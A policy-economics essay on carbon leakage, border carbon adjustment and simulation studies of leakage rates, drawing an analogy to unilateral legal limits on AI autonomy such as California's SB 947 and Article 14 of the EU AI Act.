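# Carbon leakage and border adjustment as a precedent for unilateral limits on AI autonomy

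## Unilateral limits, leakage and charges at the border

When a government regulates an industry on its own, firms in other countries do not have to follow the rule. If the rule is expensive to follow, customers may turn to those foreign firms, and the activity the government meant to reduce may continue abroad. Climate policymakers have dealt with this problem for decades. A country that puts a price on carbon dioxide may lose steelmaking, and the emissions that go with it, to countries that do not. Economists call the resulting rise in foreign emissions carbon leakage. To counter this, the European Union now imposes a charge on imports that matches the carbon cost its own producers pay.

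Governments have also begun to pass limits on AI autonomy, meaning legal rules that forbid AI to act or decide alone in some task, or that require a person to approve or oversee it. Firms bound by such a limit may have to compete with firms that are not. Would the work then move abroad, as steelmaking might, and could a similar charge at the border prevent that?

### Carbon prices and leakage

A carbon price makes a firm pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas it emits. Under a carbon tax, the government sets the price directly. Under emissions trading, it caps total emissions, issues permits up to the cap and lets firms trade them, so the market sets the price. Since 2005, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has required power producers and heavy industry to hold a permit for each tonne they emit.

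Most of the world's emissions carry no direct carbon price. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which together cover just over 29% of global emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Prices have doubled over the past decade, which tends to widen the cost gap between firms that pay them and firms that do not.

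Suppose a steel mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and the carbon price is $50 a tonne. This adds $100 to the cost of each tonne of steel. The mill can switch to a cleaner process, which is the purpose of the policy, or it can raise its prices and sell less. If a mill abroad pays nothing for its carbon, it will probably gain some of the lost sales, and its emissions will rise.

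The legal scholar Alice Pirlot uses the standard definition. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, describes carbon leakage as the increase in emissions abroad that follows a climate policy at home. The usual measure is the leakage rate:

L = (rise in emissions abroad) ÷ (cut in emissions at home)

If a policy cuts 100 tonnes at home and causes 15 extra tonnes abroad, L is 15% and the world emits 85 tonnes less. Increases abroad that would have happened without the policy do not count, but nobody can directly observe which those are.

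L can in principle exceed 100%. Suppose the home mill makes its whole 100-tonne emissions cut by selling 50 tonnes less steel, and a dirtier foreign mill, which emits 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, makes those 50 tonnes instead. Foreign emissions rise by 120 tonnes, so L is 120% and the policy leaves the climate worse off.

Competitiveness loss is the sales, output or investment that regulated firms lose to unregulated rivals, whether or not total harm rises. People often confuse it with leakage because the steel example involves both, but each can occur without the other.

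If the foreign rival that wins the same 50 tonnes of steel sales runs an electric furnace on hydropower, the home mill loses just as much business, but foreign emissions hardly change and L is close to zero. A binding cap on the rival's emissions would have much the same effect. Pirlot points out that leakage into a "closed" regime, one with a legally binding cap on total emissions, does no environmental damage, because the total stays under the cap wherever production goes. If a French mill loses orders to a Polish one, for example, the loss is only commercial, because both are under the EU ETS cap.

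Leakage can occur through fuel markets even when domestic firms lose no business to foreign competitors. When a large economy burns less coal and oil, world prices fall, and buyers elsewhere burn more. Pirlot gives three reasons why anti-leakage policies do not address this channel: extra demand abroad pushes fuel prices back up, which limits the effect; the forces behind world fuel prices are too complex to manage; and the channel does not directly affect economic activity at home. The last reason has nothing to do with the climate, which suggests that much of what governments do in the name of leakage is about competitiveness.

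### Border charges and free permits

A border carbon adjustment is meant to put the foreign mill in the same position as the home mill. C2ES's *Carbon Border Adjustments*, an explainer from a US climate policy organisation, describes the usual form as a fee on imported goods based on the greenhouse gases released in making them, sometimes with a rebate for domestic producers that export. At $50 per tonne of emissions, steel from the dirty foreign mill would owe $120 per tonne at the border, against the $100 that the home mill pays. The import fee corrects the imbalance only in the home market. The rebate is for export markets, where the home mill would otherwise bear a cost that its rivals avoid.

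Economists call the gases released in making a product its embedded emissions. These emissions leave no trace in the product, so a customs officer cannot work out the charge by inspecting it. Two steel beams can be identical even if one came from a coal-fired furnace and the other from an electric one. Someone therefore has to measure emissions at the foreign plant, and the importing country has to trust the measurement.

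The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a charge on imports of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser from 2026. California's measure, which C2ES says some observers regard as the first of its kind, is narrower and covers only imported electricity, under the state's own permit system.

Before border charges, governments mostly protected exposed industries by sparing them the carbon cost. Pirlot lists tax exemptions, subsidies and free allowances as ways of doing this. The EU's main tool is free allocation, which gives exposed industries permits without payment. If the steel mill receives two free permits for each tonne of steel it makes, it no longer pays the $100 and is less likely to lose sales to competitors. But C2ES reports that free allocation has a reputation for doing little to make industry cleaner. The EU is therefore withdrawing the free permits as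 it phases in the charge on imports.

Both tools aim to keep emissions and business from moving elsewhere. The two aims overlap enough for carbon that a government seldom has to choose between them, but they diverge much more often for AI.

### Two limits on AI autonomy

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" (Senate Bill 947) is about as clear a limit on AI autonomy as any legislature has passed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The central rule of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is that an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. "Automated decision system" covers statistical scoring as well as AI, provided the output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people.

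If the employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as a manager's evaluations, the personnel file or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output that cannot be corroborated or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must also receive written notice that a system was the main basis for the decision and that a human reviewed it. The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so it is hard to tell in advance how much real scrutiny it will produce.

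The act binds private employers, labour contractors, state and local government, and anyone who controls wages, hours or working conditions indirectly or through an agent. An employer therefore could not obviously avoid it by hiring a contractor to run the software. The penalty is $500 per violation. Parties to a union contract can waive the act if the contract contains its own protection from algorithmic management, and some federally required work on aircraft, defence and space is exempt.

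Worries about the burden on business shaped the act. HR Dive reported that Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, which also covered hiring and promotion, and had objected to its "overly broad restrictions". Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also trimmed the new bill, removing a worker's right to sue for damages and the references to "deactivation", the usual word for cutting a gig worker off from a platform. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The limit is also unilateral within the United States. Shortly before the signing, Tobey, Carr and Atleson wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other state had such a ban.

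Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in when a "high-risk" system is in use, rather than forbidding the system to act alone. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine too readily. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

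The high-risk uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include systems that make decisions on promotion or on the termination of work contracts. Both laws therefore cover dismissals made by algorithm, but California's binds the employer that uses the system, while Article 14 starts with the company that builds it. Article 14 will apply to the uses in that list from 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

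Many AI laws fall outside the definition. On the same day, Newsom signed a bill that requires employers to say in layoff notices when AI has replaced the jobs. The bill requires disclosure but does not limit what the AI may do. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also describes a rule that does qualify, which bars lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI.

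### From carbon to AI

The California act by itself is unlikely to lose a firm many customers, because dismissals are not part of what a firm sells. The parallel with steel is closer when a limit applies to work that customers pay for. If a rule required a person to approve every entry an AI agent makes in a client's accounts, domestic accounting firms would have to pay reviewers, while foreign firms would not and could offer the same bookkeeping for less. The domestic firms would then be a restrained industry competing with firms that are free of the limit. The table sets out the correspondence, which is inferred from the structure of the two problems and is not a finding of the carbon literature.

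| Role in the problem | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The rule at home | Carbon price | Limit on AI autonomy |
| The firm that bears it | Steel plant | Firm using AI |
| What the buyer cannot see | Embedded emissions | Unsupervised AI work behind a product or service |
| What may grow elsewhere | Tonnes emitted abroad | Autonomous work done abroad |

The analogy is weakest in the top row. A border charge can copy a carbon price because the price is a number, but a limit on autonomy is an instruction whose cost depends on how long the reviewer takes, what the reviewer earns and how much faster the AI would have gone alone. Climate policy has faced a similar difficulty in the United States, which has no federal carbon price. C2ES notes that the Biden administration acknowledged how hard it is to calculate the environmental cost without one. Some US proposals would instead infer an implicit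 price from the whole body of regulation. A border charge for AI would also have to start without an explicit price.

### Where the harm falls

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, so each tonne that reappears abroad cancels a tonne cut at home. Leakage is therefore a problem for climate policy as well as for the steel industry. With autonomous AI, some harms cross borders, but others stay where the system is used.

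A little notation makes the difference plain. Let C be the amount of harmful activity that a rule stops at home, and R the extra amount that it causes abroad. Let s be the harm that one unit of activity abroad does to people at home, as a fraction of the harm that one unit at home does to them. The benefit to people at home is then proportional to

C − s × R

For carbon, s is 1, so a cut of 100 at home and a rise of 15 abroad give a benefit of 85, consistent with a leakage rate of 15%.

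Kobie (2026) reported in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that the office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind the California act, pointed to people who had been fired by mistake because of workplace-management software. If a Texas employer lets software dismiss its staff, no worker in California loses a job as a result. For unfair dismissal, then, s is zero and the benefit is the full 100, however much automated firing happens elsewhere.

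A large cyberattack is different, because an unsupervised AI agent that can break into computer networks can attack a hospital in California about as easily from a data centre on another continent as from one nearby. In that case s may be close to 1, and a rule that only pushed such agents abroad would protect hardly anyone.

The value of s depends on whose harm the lawmakers care about, and a legislature that wanted to protect workers everywhere would have to count the Texans too. The formula also leaves out the cost of lost business. If every employer covered by the act moved away, no Californian would be unfairly dismissed by software, but only because the jobs had gone. A government might reasonably want to prevent such a serious loss of competitiveness, but it would not be leakage in the sense that matters for carbon, since the harm the rule was written to stop would not have come back.

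Most of the uses in Annex III look local in this sense. The list includes systems that mark exams, score credit, award benefits and assess asylum claims, and a bad decision usually harms the person it was about. Safety components in the electricity supply are a likely exception, because a failure can spread across connected grids. So for most uses the EU classes as high-risk, relocation would take business away without defeating the rule's purpose, and the case for a border charge would have to rest on protecting industry. The environmental argument for border adjustment is that without it the harm moves abroad and comes back. That argument applies only to limits on AI whose harm crosses borders.

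## What economic theory says a border charge can and cannot do

A border charge applies only to goods that cross a border. Carbon can also leak through the world fuel market, even when no steel is traded, so how useful a charge is depends partly on how the leakage happens.

### How carbon leaks

When a carbon price raises costs at home, a domestic steel mill may lose orders to a foreign one, or its owner may build the next mill abroad. Cameron and Baudry (2022), in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, group both under competition. According to Weisbach and Kortum (2023), in *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, a firm gains by producing abroad and shipping the steel back if the extra production cost plus freight is less than the tax. If the tax adds $100 to a tonne of steel, a firm that would face $60 in extra costs abroad and $30 in freight gains $10 a tonne by moving.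 The loss of investment tends to last longer than the loss of orders, because a mill can win back a customer when prices change, but a firm that has built a furnace abroad will probably run it for decades.

How much leaks through the fuel market depends on who responds more when the world price of coal falls. Foreign users burn more and mines produce less, and the leakage rate through this channel is the foreign users' share of that adjustment. A textbook supply-and-demand calculation gives

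L = (d × F) ÷ (d × F + s × W)

where F is foreign fuel use, W is world fuel supply, d is the percentage by which foreign use rises when the price falls by 1%, and s is the percentage by which supply shrinks. Suppose foreign countries burn 80 of every 100 tonnes of coal and d is 0.5. If mines respond strongly, with s at 1, L is 29%. If they keep digging almost regardless of price, with s at 0.2, L is 67%.

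Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, reach the same conclusion about the fuel channel with a fuller model. They also find that leakage through competition grows when fuel supply responds more to price and shrinks when fuel demand does, the opposite of the fuel channel. The two channels reinforce each other. In their simulations of EU policy, the fuel channel is larger unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand hardly responds. Border charges and free permits tied to output work best under those same conditions, so they are least effective where the fuel channel is strongest.

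Weisbach and Kortum explain why a border charge leaves this channel open. A carbon price with full border adjustment falls on what people at home consume, wherever it was made. It therefore still reduces home demand for fuel, which lowers the world price and leads foreigners to burn more. A tax on extracting fuel at home reduces supply and raises the world price, so foreigners burn less, although foreign producers extract more. Weisbach and Kortum therefore propose splitting the tax, for example into $40 a tonne on extraction and $60 on emissions from production, so that the two effects on the world price roughly cancel. A later paper, *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy* (Kortum and Weisbach, 2025), derives the best policy for a group of countries acting alone. That policy taxes extraction at the full global damage per tonne, taxes imports at a lower rate, and subsidises some low-carbon exports.

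A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad. It gives firms a reason to invent cleaner processes, which firms in countries with no carbon price may adopt. If emissions fall abroad as well as at home, leakage is negative, a possibility that Cameron and Baudry say policymakers seldom discuss. The effect seems to depend on the kind of policy. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper, finds that technology support and non-price regulations tend to lower the carbon intensity of a country's imports.

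### The classic case for a border charge

The theory of border charges goes back to Markusen's *International externalities and optimal tax structures* (1975). It models two trading countries in which pollution from production in one harms the other, and asks which taxes would be best for one country acting alone. According to *Optimal environmental border adjustments under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Balistreri, Kaffine and Yonezawa, 2019), Markusen found that the country should tax its own polluters at the value of the damage they do and put a tariff on the polluting import.

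That tariff has an environmental part, which discourages foreign production of the dirty good, and a strategic part, which benefits the importer at foreign sellers' expense. When a large importer buys less, the price those sellers receive falls. A purely selfish country would want the strategic part even if the imports caused no pollution.

In *Should a Carbon Tax be Differentiated Across Sectors?* (1994; journal version 1996), Hoel showed that a government should charge every sector at home the same carbon price if it can put tariffs on all traded goods. The tariffs then deal with foreign emissions, so the government does not need to tax steelmaking, which could move abroad, less than home heating, which cannot. If the government cannot use tariffs, the best it can do is set different rates for different sectors. But Hoel also thought that whatever prevents a government from setting good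 tariffs, such as poor information or political pressure, would probably prevent it from setting good sector-by-sector taxes.

It is tempting to conclude that imports should pay exactly the domestic carbon price, and many proposals assume this. Balistreri and colleagues argue that it is too high. When a large country imports less steel, the price of steel abroad falls, and foreign buyers take some of what the large country no longer wants. Foreign production therefore drops by less than imports do. After removing the strategic motive from Markusen's model, they find that the best charge per tonne of carbon obeys

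border charge ÷ home carbon price = fall in foreign production ÷ fall in imports

Suppose a charge cuts steel imports by 100 tonnes and foreign buyers take 60 of those tonnes instead. Foreign mills then make only 40 tonnes less, so the charge should be 40% of the home carbon price, or $20 if the home price is $50. In a simulation of rich countries' imports of aluminium and similar metals, Balistreri and colleagues put the right charge at about 40% of a domestic carbon price of $35. When they included the strategic motive to gain at trading partners' expense, the charge rose to $101. A government that sets a high border charge may therefore be taking money from its trading partners as well as protecting the climate.

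The same formula gives zero for a country whose purchases are too small to move the world price, because foreign mills can sell their steel elsewhere and produce as much as before. A border charge could still keep the country's own mills in business, but it would not reduce emissions from foreign mills.

### Steel under four policies

This example uses the two mills from the previous section and leaves out freight. All figures are illustrative. The home mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the foreign mill emits 2.4, and the home carbon price is $50. Before any carbon cost, steel costs $600 a tonne to make at home and $640 abroad, so with no climate policy the home mill would win both markets. The table shows the cost of supplying steel from each mill under four policies.

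| Policy | Home market | Export market |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price alone | Home $700, foreign $640: foreign mill wins | Home $700, foreign $640: foreign mill wins |
| Carbon price with free allocation | Home $600, foreign $640: home mill wins | Home $600, foreign $640: home mill wins |
| Carbon price with import charge | Home $700, foreign $760: home mill wins | Home $700, foreign $640: foreign mill wins |
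| Carbon price with import charge and export rebate | Home $700, foreign $760: home mill wins | Home $600, foreign $640: home mill wins |

Free allocation and the full border adjustment have the same winners, but home customers pay different prices. Under free allocation, competition keeps steel below $640, so a builder has no new reason to use less of it. Steel costs at least $700 under the full adjustment, so the builder may redesign the frame or switch to timber.

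Free permits need not weaken the mill's incentive to cut emissions, as long as the number it receives does not depend on how much it emits. Suppose that, for each tonne of steel, the mill can spend $15 to emit half a tonne less. It receives two free permits, now needs only one and a half, and sells the spare half for $25, gaining $10 after the cost of the cut. A mill that buys all its permits also gains $10, because it spends $25 less on them.

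This equivalence does not seem to hold in practice. Cameron and Baudry cite evidence that firms behave differently when they have to buy their permits, and suggest two reasons. Managers may wrongly assume that using a free permit costs nothing, or a larger total bill may push them into long-term investments that a smaller one would not. Either could help explain the poor reputation of free allocation that C2ES reports.

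### Free permits and border charges with many firms

*The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies* (Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli, 2024) makes the same comparison in a model where home firms have different costs of cutting emissions. Foreign firms pay no carbon price, are at least as dirty as home firms, and can supply any amount at a constant cost. Home firms decide how much to cut by comparing the cost of cutting with the carbon price, and the share of permits they get free doesn't affect that decision. A larger free share keeps more of them in business, including dirtier ones that would otherwise have closed.

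Trade depends on the price at which home firms alone could just meet home demand. With an import charge, the home country imports if that price is above the foreign cost plus the charge, and exports if it is below the foreign cost. In between, there is no trade because imports can't undercut home firms in their own market and home firms are too expensive abroad, as in the third row of the steel table. An export rebate widens the range of prices at which home firms can export, and if their steel replaces dirtier foreign steel, global emissions fall. Ambec and colleagues call this reverse leakage. Free permits can also cause it, but they make steel cheaper at home too.

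Ambec and colleagues then fitted the model to EU cement and steel, with Turkey and Russia as the foreign suppliers and a carbon price of €162 a tonne, based on a recent published estimate of the damage each tonne does. In the model, with an import charge in place, the EU began to export cement once 60% of permits were free, and steel once the share passed 80%. Export rebates led to the same switch with less support. They present the exercise as an illustration of how the policies work, not as a forecast for the European economy.

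Ambec and colleagues conclude that a government introducing a border charge would do better to drop free permits at once than to withdraw them while it phases in the charge. If home firms still get half their permits free, it seems fair to halve the import charge too. In the steel example, this saves the home mill $50 a tonne but the foreign mill $60, because the foreign mill is dirtier. The home mill's advantage in its own market shrinks from $60 to $50, so under this arrangement more free permits mean more leakage.

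Unlike Balistreri and colleagues, Ambec and colleagues find that imports should pay the full domestic carbon price when that price equals the damage from emissions. The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about foreign supply. Ambec and colleagues assume that foreign mills can produce any amount at the same cost, so the price abroad does not fall when the home country buys less, and foreign customers have no reason to buy more. Foreign mills then cut their output by one tonne for every tonne that the home country stops importing. In practice, steel plants have limited capacity and their costs rise with output, at least in the short run, so the lower charge that Balistreri and colleagues support seems better founded. Ambec and colleagues acknowledge that a falling foreign price would reduce the benefit they calculate. Their model also leaves out the fuel market.

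An import charge alone leaves exporters exposed, whatever its level. Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026), writing for the German Environment Agency, compare four ways of helping EU exporters as the EU phases out free permits: export rebates, free permits linked to exports, a slower phase-out in some sectors, and aid for cleaner production. They find that each involves a different trade-off between protection, incentives to cut emissions, cost and paperwork.

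The case for a rebate may also depend on how clean the home firm is. *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* models one firm in a regulated North and one in an unregulated South. It finds that an import charge with export rebates prevents leakage through relocation if the northern firm emits more than half as much per unit as the southern firm. The two mills in the example meet this condition, at 2 tonnes against 2.4.

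### An adjustment without foreign emissions data

The import charges in the table and in Ambec and colleagues' model both require the regulator to know how much the foreign mill emits. *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* (Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the universities of Bonn and Mannheim, proposes a Leakage Border Adjustment Mechanism (LBAM) that does not require this information. The government sets each product's tariff to bring imports back to the level they would have had without the rise in the carbon price, rather than taxing the carbon in each import. A matching subsidy can do the same for exports.

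Suppose the carbon price again adds $100 per tonne to the cost of domestic steel, and that for every $10 rise in the price of steel, domestic buyers purchase 1 million tonnes less and domestic mills, if their costs stay the same, supply 3 million tonnes more. A tariff of $75 per tonne then leaves imports unchanged. It raises the domestic price by $75, so buyers purchase 7.5 million tonnes less. Mills receive $75 more per tonne but their costs rise by $100, so they are $25 worse off per tonne and also supply 7.5 million tonnes less. The tariff is smaller than the carbon cost because buyers respond to the higher price by purchasing less steel.

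The government can do that calculation without knowing the foreign mill's emissions. It needs to know how home demand for imports responds to price, how foreign supply of exports responds to price, and how much the carbon price raises costs at home. In the simple example it does not need the second, because foreign mills sell the same amount at the same price as before. Campolmi and colleagues estimate all three from trade statistics and records of German firms. Every foreign supplier without an equivalent carbon price faces the same tariff, so a company with several plants gains nothing by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere (resource shuffling).

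They tested the idea in a model of 57 countries and 131 industries, raising the EU's carbon price from $15 to $105 a tonne.

| Border measure | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| CBAM, limited to a few sectors | 0.87% |
| LBAM tariff on imports | 0.97% |
| LBAM tariff and export subsidy | 1.28% |
| Ideal charge on all imports, with truthful emissions data | 1.43% |

The full version of LBAM closes about three quarters of the gap between no border measure and the ideal one, with tariffs that average 1.3% and export subsidies that average 3.6%. Most of the improvement comes from the subsidies, which raise legal problems under world trade rules.

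The comparison is somewhat generous to LBAM. Campolmi and colleagues hold energy prices fixed, which rules out leakage through the fuel market. They also hold the number of firms fixed, so the comparison is little help in predicting where companies will build their next plants. LBAM lacks one of the main attractions of a carbon-based charge, the incentive for foreign producers to cut their emissions. A foreign mill that halves its emissions pays the same tariff as before. Campolmi and colleagues accept this, but they think the EU has let its wish to extend carbon pricing abroad interfere with preventing leakage.

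### The same channels for AI

None of this research deals with AI, so applying it here is reasoning by analogy. Firms subject to a limit on AI autonomy could lose market share, and distance would protect them less than it protects steelmakers, because freight adds to the price of imported steel while sending a set of accounts abroad costs almost nothing. A modest difference in the cost of supervision might be enough to move work abroad. Language, professional licensing and clients' trust in local firms would slow this shift, and for some services they may matter more than price.

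Relocation could also be quicker, since an accounting firm can run its AI agents elsewhere without building a new factory. How much a firm gains by moving would depend largely on how the legislature drafts the limit. Weisbach and Kortum observe that every existing carbon price they know of applies where the smokestack or tailpipe is, so a firm can avoid the price by moving the smokestack. If a limit on AI applied instead to any service sold to a customer in the jurisdiction, a firm would gain nothing in that market by moving, though it would still have a reason to move the work it does for foreign customers.

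The market for chips and computing is the counterpart of the fuel market. If a large economy restricts autonomous AI and its firms buy less computing, computing becomes cheaper elsewhere and firms abroad can run more agents. The formula for fuel suggests that this effect would be largest in the short run. Chip factories take years to build, so supply is nearly fixed at first, and most of the computing that home firms give up would go to someone else. Over time, manufacturers would build fewer factories and the effect would shrink. A charge on imported AI services would not prevent it, for the same reason that a charge on imported steel does not keep coal from getting cheaper abroad.

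But the parallel is looser here, because burning coal always emits carbon, while a chip can run a closely supervised system as easily as an unsupervised one. A limit on autonomy might not reduce demand for computing, and would increase it if firms complied by having a second AI system check the first before a person signs off.

The technology channel may be the most promising. A limit gives developers a reason to make supervision cheaper, for instance with software that picks out the few entries in a set of accounts that a person needs to check. It also favours non-agentic tools, which answer questions or suggest actions but do not carry them out. Foreign firms might adopt either without being legally required to, because errors are expensive for them too. But clean technology spreads most easily when it costs no more than the dirty kind, and human supervision always includes a wage. As unsupervised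 systems become more reliable, foreign firms will have less reason to pay for supervision.

### What needs a common unit of harm

Hoel's case for one carbon price across all sectors depends on every tonne being equally harmful. Weisbach and Kortum explain that a uniform price, which leads firms to make the cheapest cuts first, wherever those are, makes sense only under that condition. The argument for charging imports at or near the domestic rate also depends on equal harm, as does Ambec and colleagues' finding that an import charge raises welfare. They say their finding holds only if regulators measure foreign emissions properly.

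AI autonomy has no unit comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide. A government could count decisions that no person reviewed, but an AI agent that misfiles a thousand receipts does far less harm than one that wrongly sends a client's savings to a stranger. A flat charge per unreviewed decision would cost a thousand times more for the receipts. Firms would cut back on whatever decisions were cheapest to give up, which would not necessarily be the dangerous ones. The regulator would also struggle to tell from finished accounts whether anyone had checked them, so a careful foreign firm could not easily earn a lower charge than a careless one.

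An adjustment like LBAM would avoid some of these difficulties, because a government could set it without inspecting any foreign firm. The government would need to know how much its own limit adds to costs and to estimate how trade responds to price. Both figures would be harder to get for AI than for steel, because the cost of supervision varies from task to task and estimates from past trade would quickly become outdated as the technology improves. Still, such a tariff could in principle keep bookkeeping imports at their level before the limit.

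That would not necessarily reduce harm. Campolmi and colleagues can count steady imports as a climate gain because they assume that foreign production is dirtier and that a tonne emitted abroad does as much damage as one emitted at home. But many uses of AI cause only local harm, and for those an export subsidy that won back foreign customers would benefit the home industry without making people at home any safer.

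## Simulation studies of how much activity leaks

Nobody can observe how much steel foreign mills would have made if Europe had never put a price on carbon. Economists therefore build a model of the economy, solve it once without the policy and once with it, and compare foreign emissions in the two versions. Most predictions of leakage rates come from these simulations.

### How a model produces a leakage rate

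The usual tool is a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which covers whole economies rather than one industry. A modeller starts with a database of what each industry in each country bought, sold and burned as fuel in a single year, then adds equations for how firms and households respond to prices, set so that the model reproduces that year when nothing changes. Next, the modeller puts a carbon price on one region, and a computer looks for new prices for steel, coal, labour and everything else at which supply again equals demand in every market. The modeller then calculates the leakage rate from the resulting changes in emissions inside and outside the region.

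The answer depends heavily on how readily buyers swap foreign goods for domestic ones. In the steel table in the previous section, the cheaper mill won the whole market. CGE models usually treat home and foreign steel as slightly different goods, so buyers who face a higher home price switch only some of their orders. The parameter that governs this is the Armington elasticity, σ:

imports ÷ home sales = k × (home price ÷ import price)^σ

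The constant k makes the equation fit the starting data. Suppose customers buy 100 tonnes of steel, 80 from the home mill and 20 from abroad. The $50 carbon price leads the home mill to spend $15 a tonne on cutting its emissions from 2 tonnes to 1.5 per tonne of steel. With that spending and the carbon price on its remaining emissions, its steel costs $690 a tonne instead of $600. The foreign mill still emits 2.4 tonnes per tonne of steel. If the foreign price and total purchases stay the same, imports rise to about 25 tonnes when σ is 2 and about 30 when σ is 4. The leakage rate is about 25% when σ is 2 and 45% when σ is 4, although the mills and the policy are the same in both cases.

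A CGE model does this for many industries at once and usually tracks the fuel market too. The fuel formula in the previous section shows one reason the size of the coalition (the group of countries that price carbon) matters. With d at 0.5 and s at 1, L was 29% when countries outside the coalition burned 80 of every 100 tonnes of coal. If they burn only 30, L falls to 13%. A larger coalition also leaves fewer foreign mills to take orders away from its own.

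The effect of a stricter policy on the leakage rate is harder to predict. The rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, and a stricter policy raises both.

### Two reviews of the simulations

Branger and Quirion believed their paper *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2013; journal version 2014) was the first statistical summary of this literature. They collected 310 estimates of the leakage rate from 25 studies dated 2004 to 2012, and no estimate was close to 100%. Leakage rates typically ranged from 5% to 25% without border adjustment, with an average of 14%, and from -5% to 15% with it, with an average of 6%.

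Those averages mix studies with different assumptions, so Branger and Quirion also ran a regression that held the other assumptions constant. Their surest result was that border adjustment lowers the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points. Applying the adjustment to all sectors instead of only heavy industry lowers the rate by a further 11 points, and adding export rebates lowers it by 4. The EU's charge covers few sectors and gives no rebates, while 87% of the simulated adjustments included rebates, so the 6-point figure may overstate how much the EU's charge reduces leakage.

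Border adjustment leaves some leakage in most of the CGE models, which Branger and Quirion attribute to the fuel market. Models of a single industry mostly leave that market out, and in those the adjustment tends to remove leakage altogether. The single-industry models also predict that heavy industry's output will fall by more than double the CGE average of 2%. Branger and Quirion think this is because customers in those models use less steel and cement. A border charge cannot recover those sales because they were not lost to foreign producers.

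*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies, 41 of them simulations. Of the simulations, 25 reported leakage rates that could be pooled. These rates ranged from -8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Chen and colleagues warn against treating that average as a forecast for any particular scheme. Their sample includes permit systems in groups of US states, where a power company can import electricity from a neighbouring state that has no carbon price. One simulation of California's system estimated leakage at 45%.

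The table compares the regressions from the two reviews. Each effect is a change in the leakage rate in percentage points, with other assumptions held constant.

| Assumption | Branger and Quirion | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition covers another 10% of world emissions | -1.4 | -4.8 |
| Border adjustment | -6 | -8 |
| CGE model instead of another type | +9 | -17 |

The reviews agree that larger coalitions leak less, but one estimate is more than three times the other. Which countries join probably matters as much as how many. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which leakage through competition fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort, because China has a large market and energy-intensive production.

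The reviews contradict each other on how the type of model affects estimated leakage. In Branger and Quirion's sample, the CGE models show more leakage because they include the fuel market and most of the others do not. In the newer sample, many of the non-CGE models cover electricity or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage is high. The differences between CGE and other models therefore partly reflect what each study covered.

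The evidence is just as unsettled on whether stricter targets increase leakage. Branger and Quirion describe two simulations in which Europe's emissions target rose from a 10% cut to a 30% cut. The leakage rate fell from 32% to 27% in one and rose from 15% to 21% in the other. Chen and colleagues find that the size of the target has no clear effect on leakage and that a higher carbon price is associated with very slightly lower leakage.

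In Branger and Quirion's regression, leakage rates are, as expected, about 3.4 percentage points higher with high Armington elasticities, which represent easy substitution between domestic and foreign goods, than with low ones. Chen and colleagues find an effect in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant, perhaps because few of their estimates varied the parameter.

About half the variation in the older sample remains unexplained. Of the 25 studies, 14 came from one special issue of a journal, and nearly all the CGE models used the same trade database, so agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

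### Aluminium and steel

Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, modelled only two industries, but in much finer detail than a CGE model. They gathered data on costs, capacity and emissions for nearly all the world's aluminium smelters and steel mills. In their model, a plant produces more when the price it receives, after any carbon charge, rises relative to its costs, and it sells wherever it earns most. They estimated from past data that a 1% price rise reduces demand by 0.93% and increases supply by about 0.6%.

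They then simulated a carbon tax of $100 a tonne, once in Europe alone (the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein) and once in Europe and China together, with no carbon price elsewhere. The table gives changes in emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Each leakage rate is the second column of figures divided by the first.

| Coalition and policy | Cut inside | Rise outside | Leakage rate | Net global cut |
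|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, tax alone | 24.8 | 7.7 | 31% | 17.1 |
| Europe, tax and border charge | 24.0 | 5.6 | 23% | 18.5 |
| Europe and China, tax alone | 378.5 | 38.5 | 10% | 340.0 |
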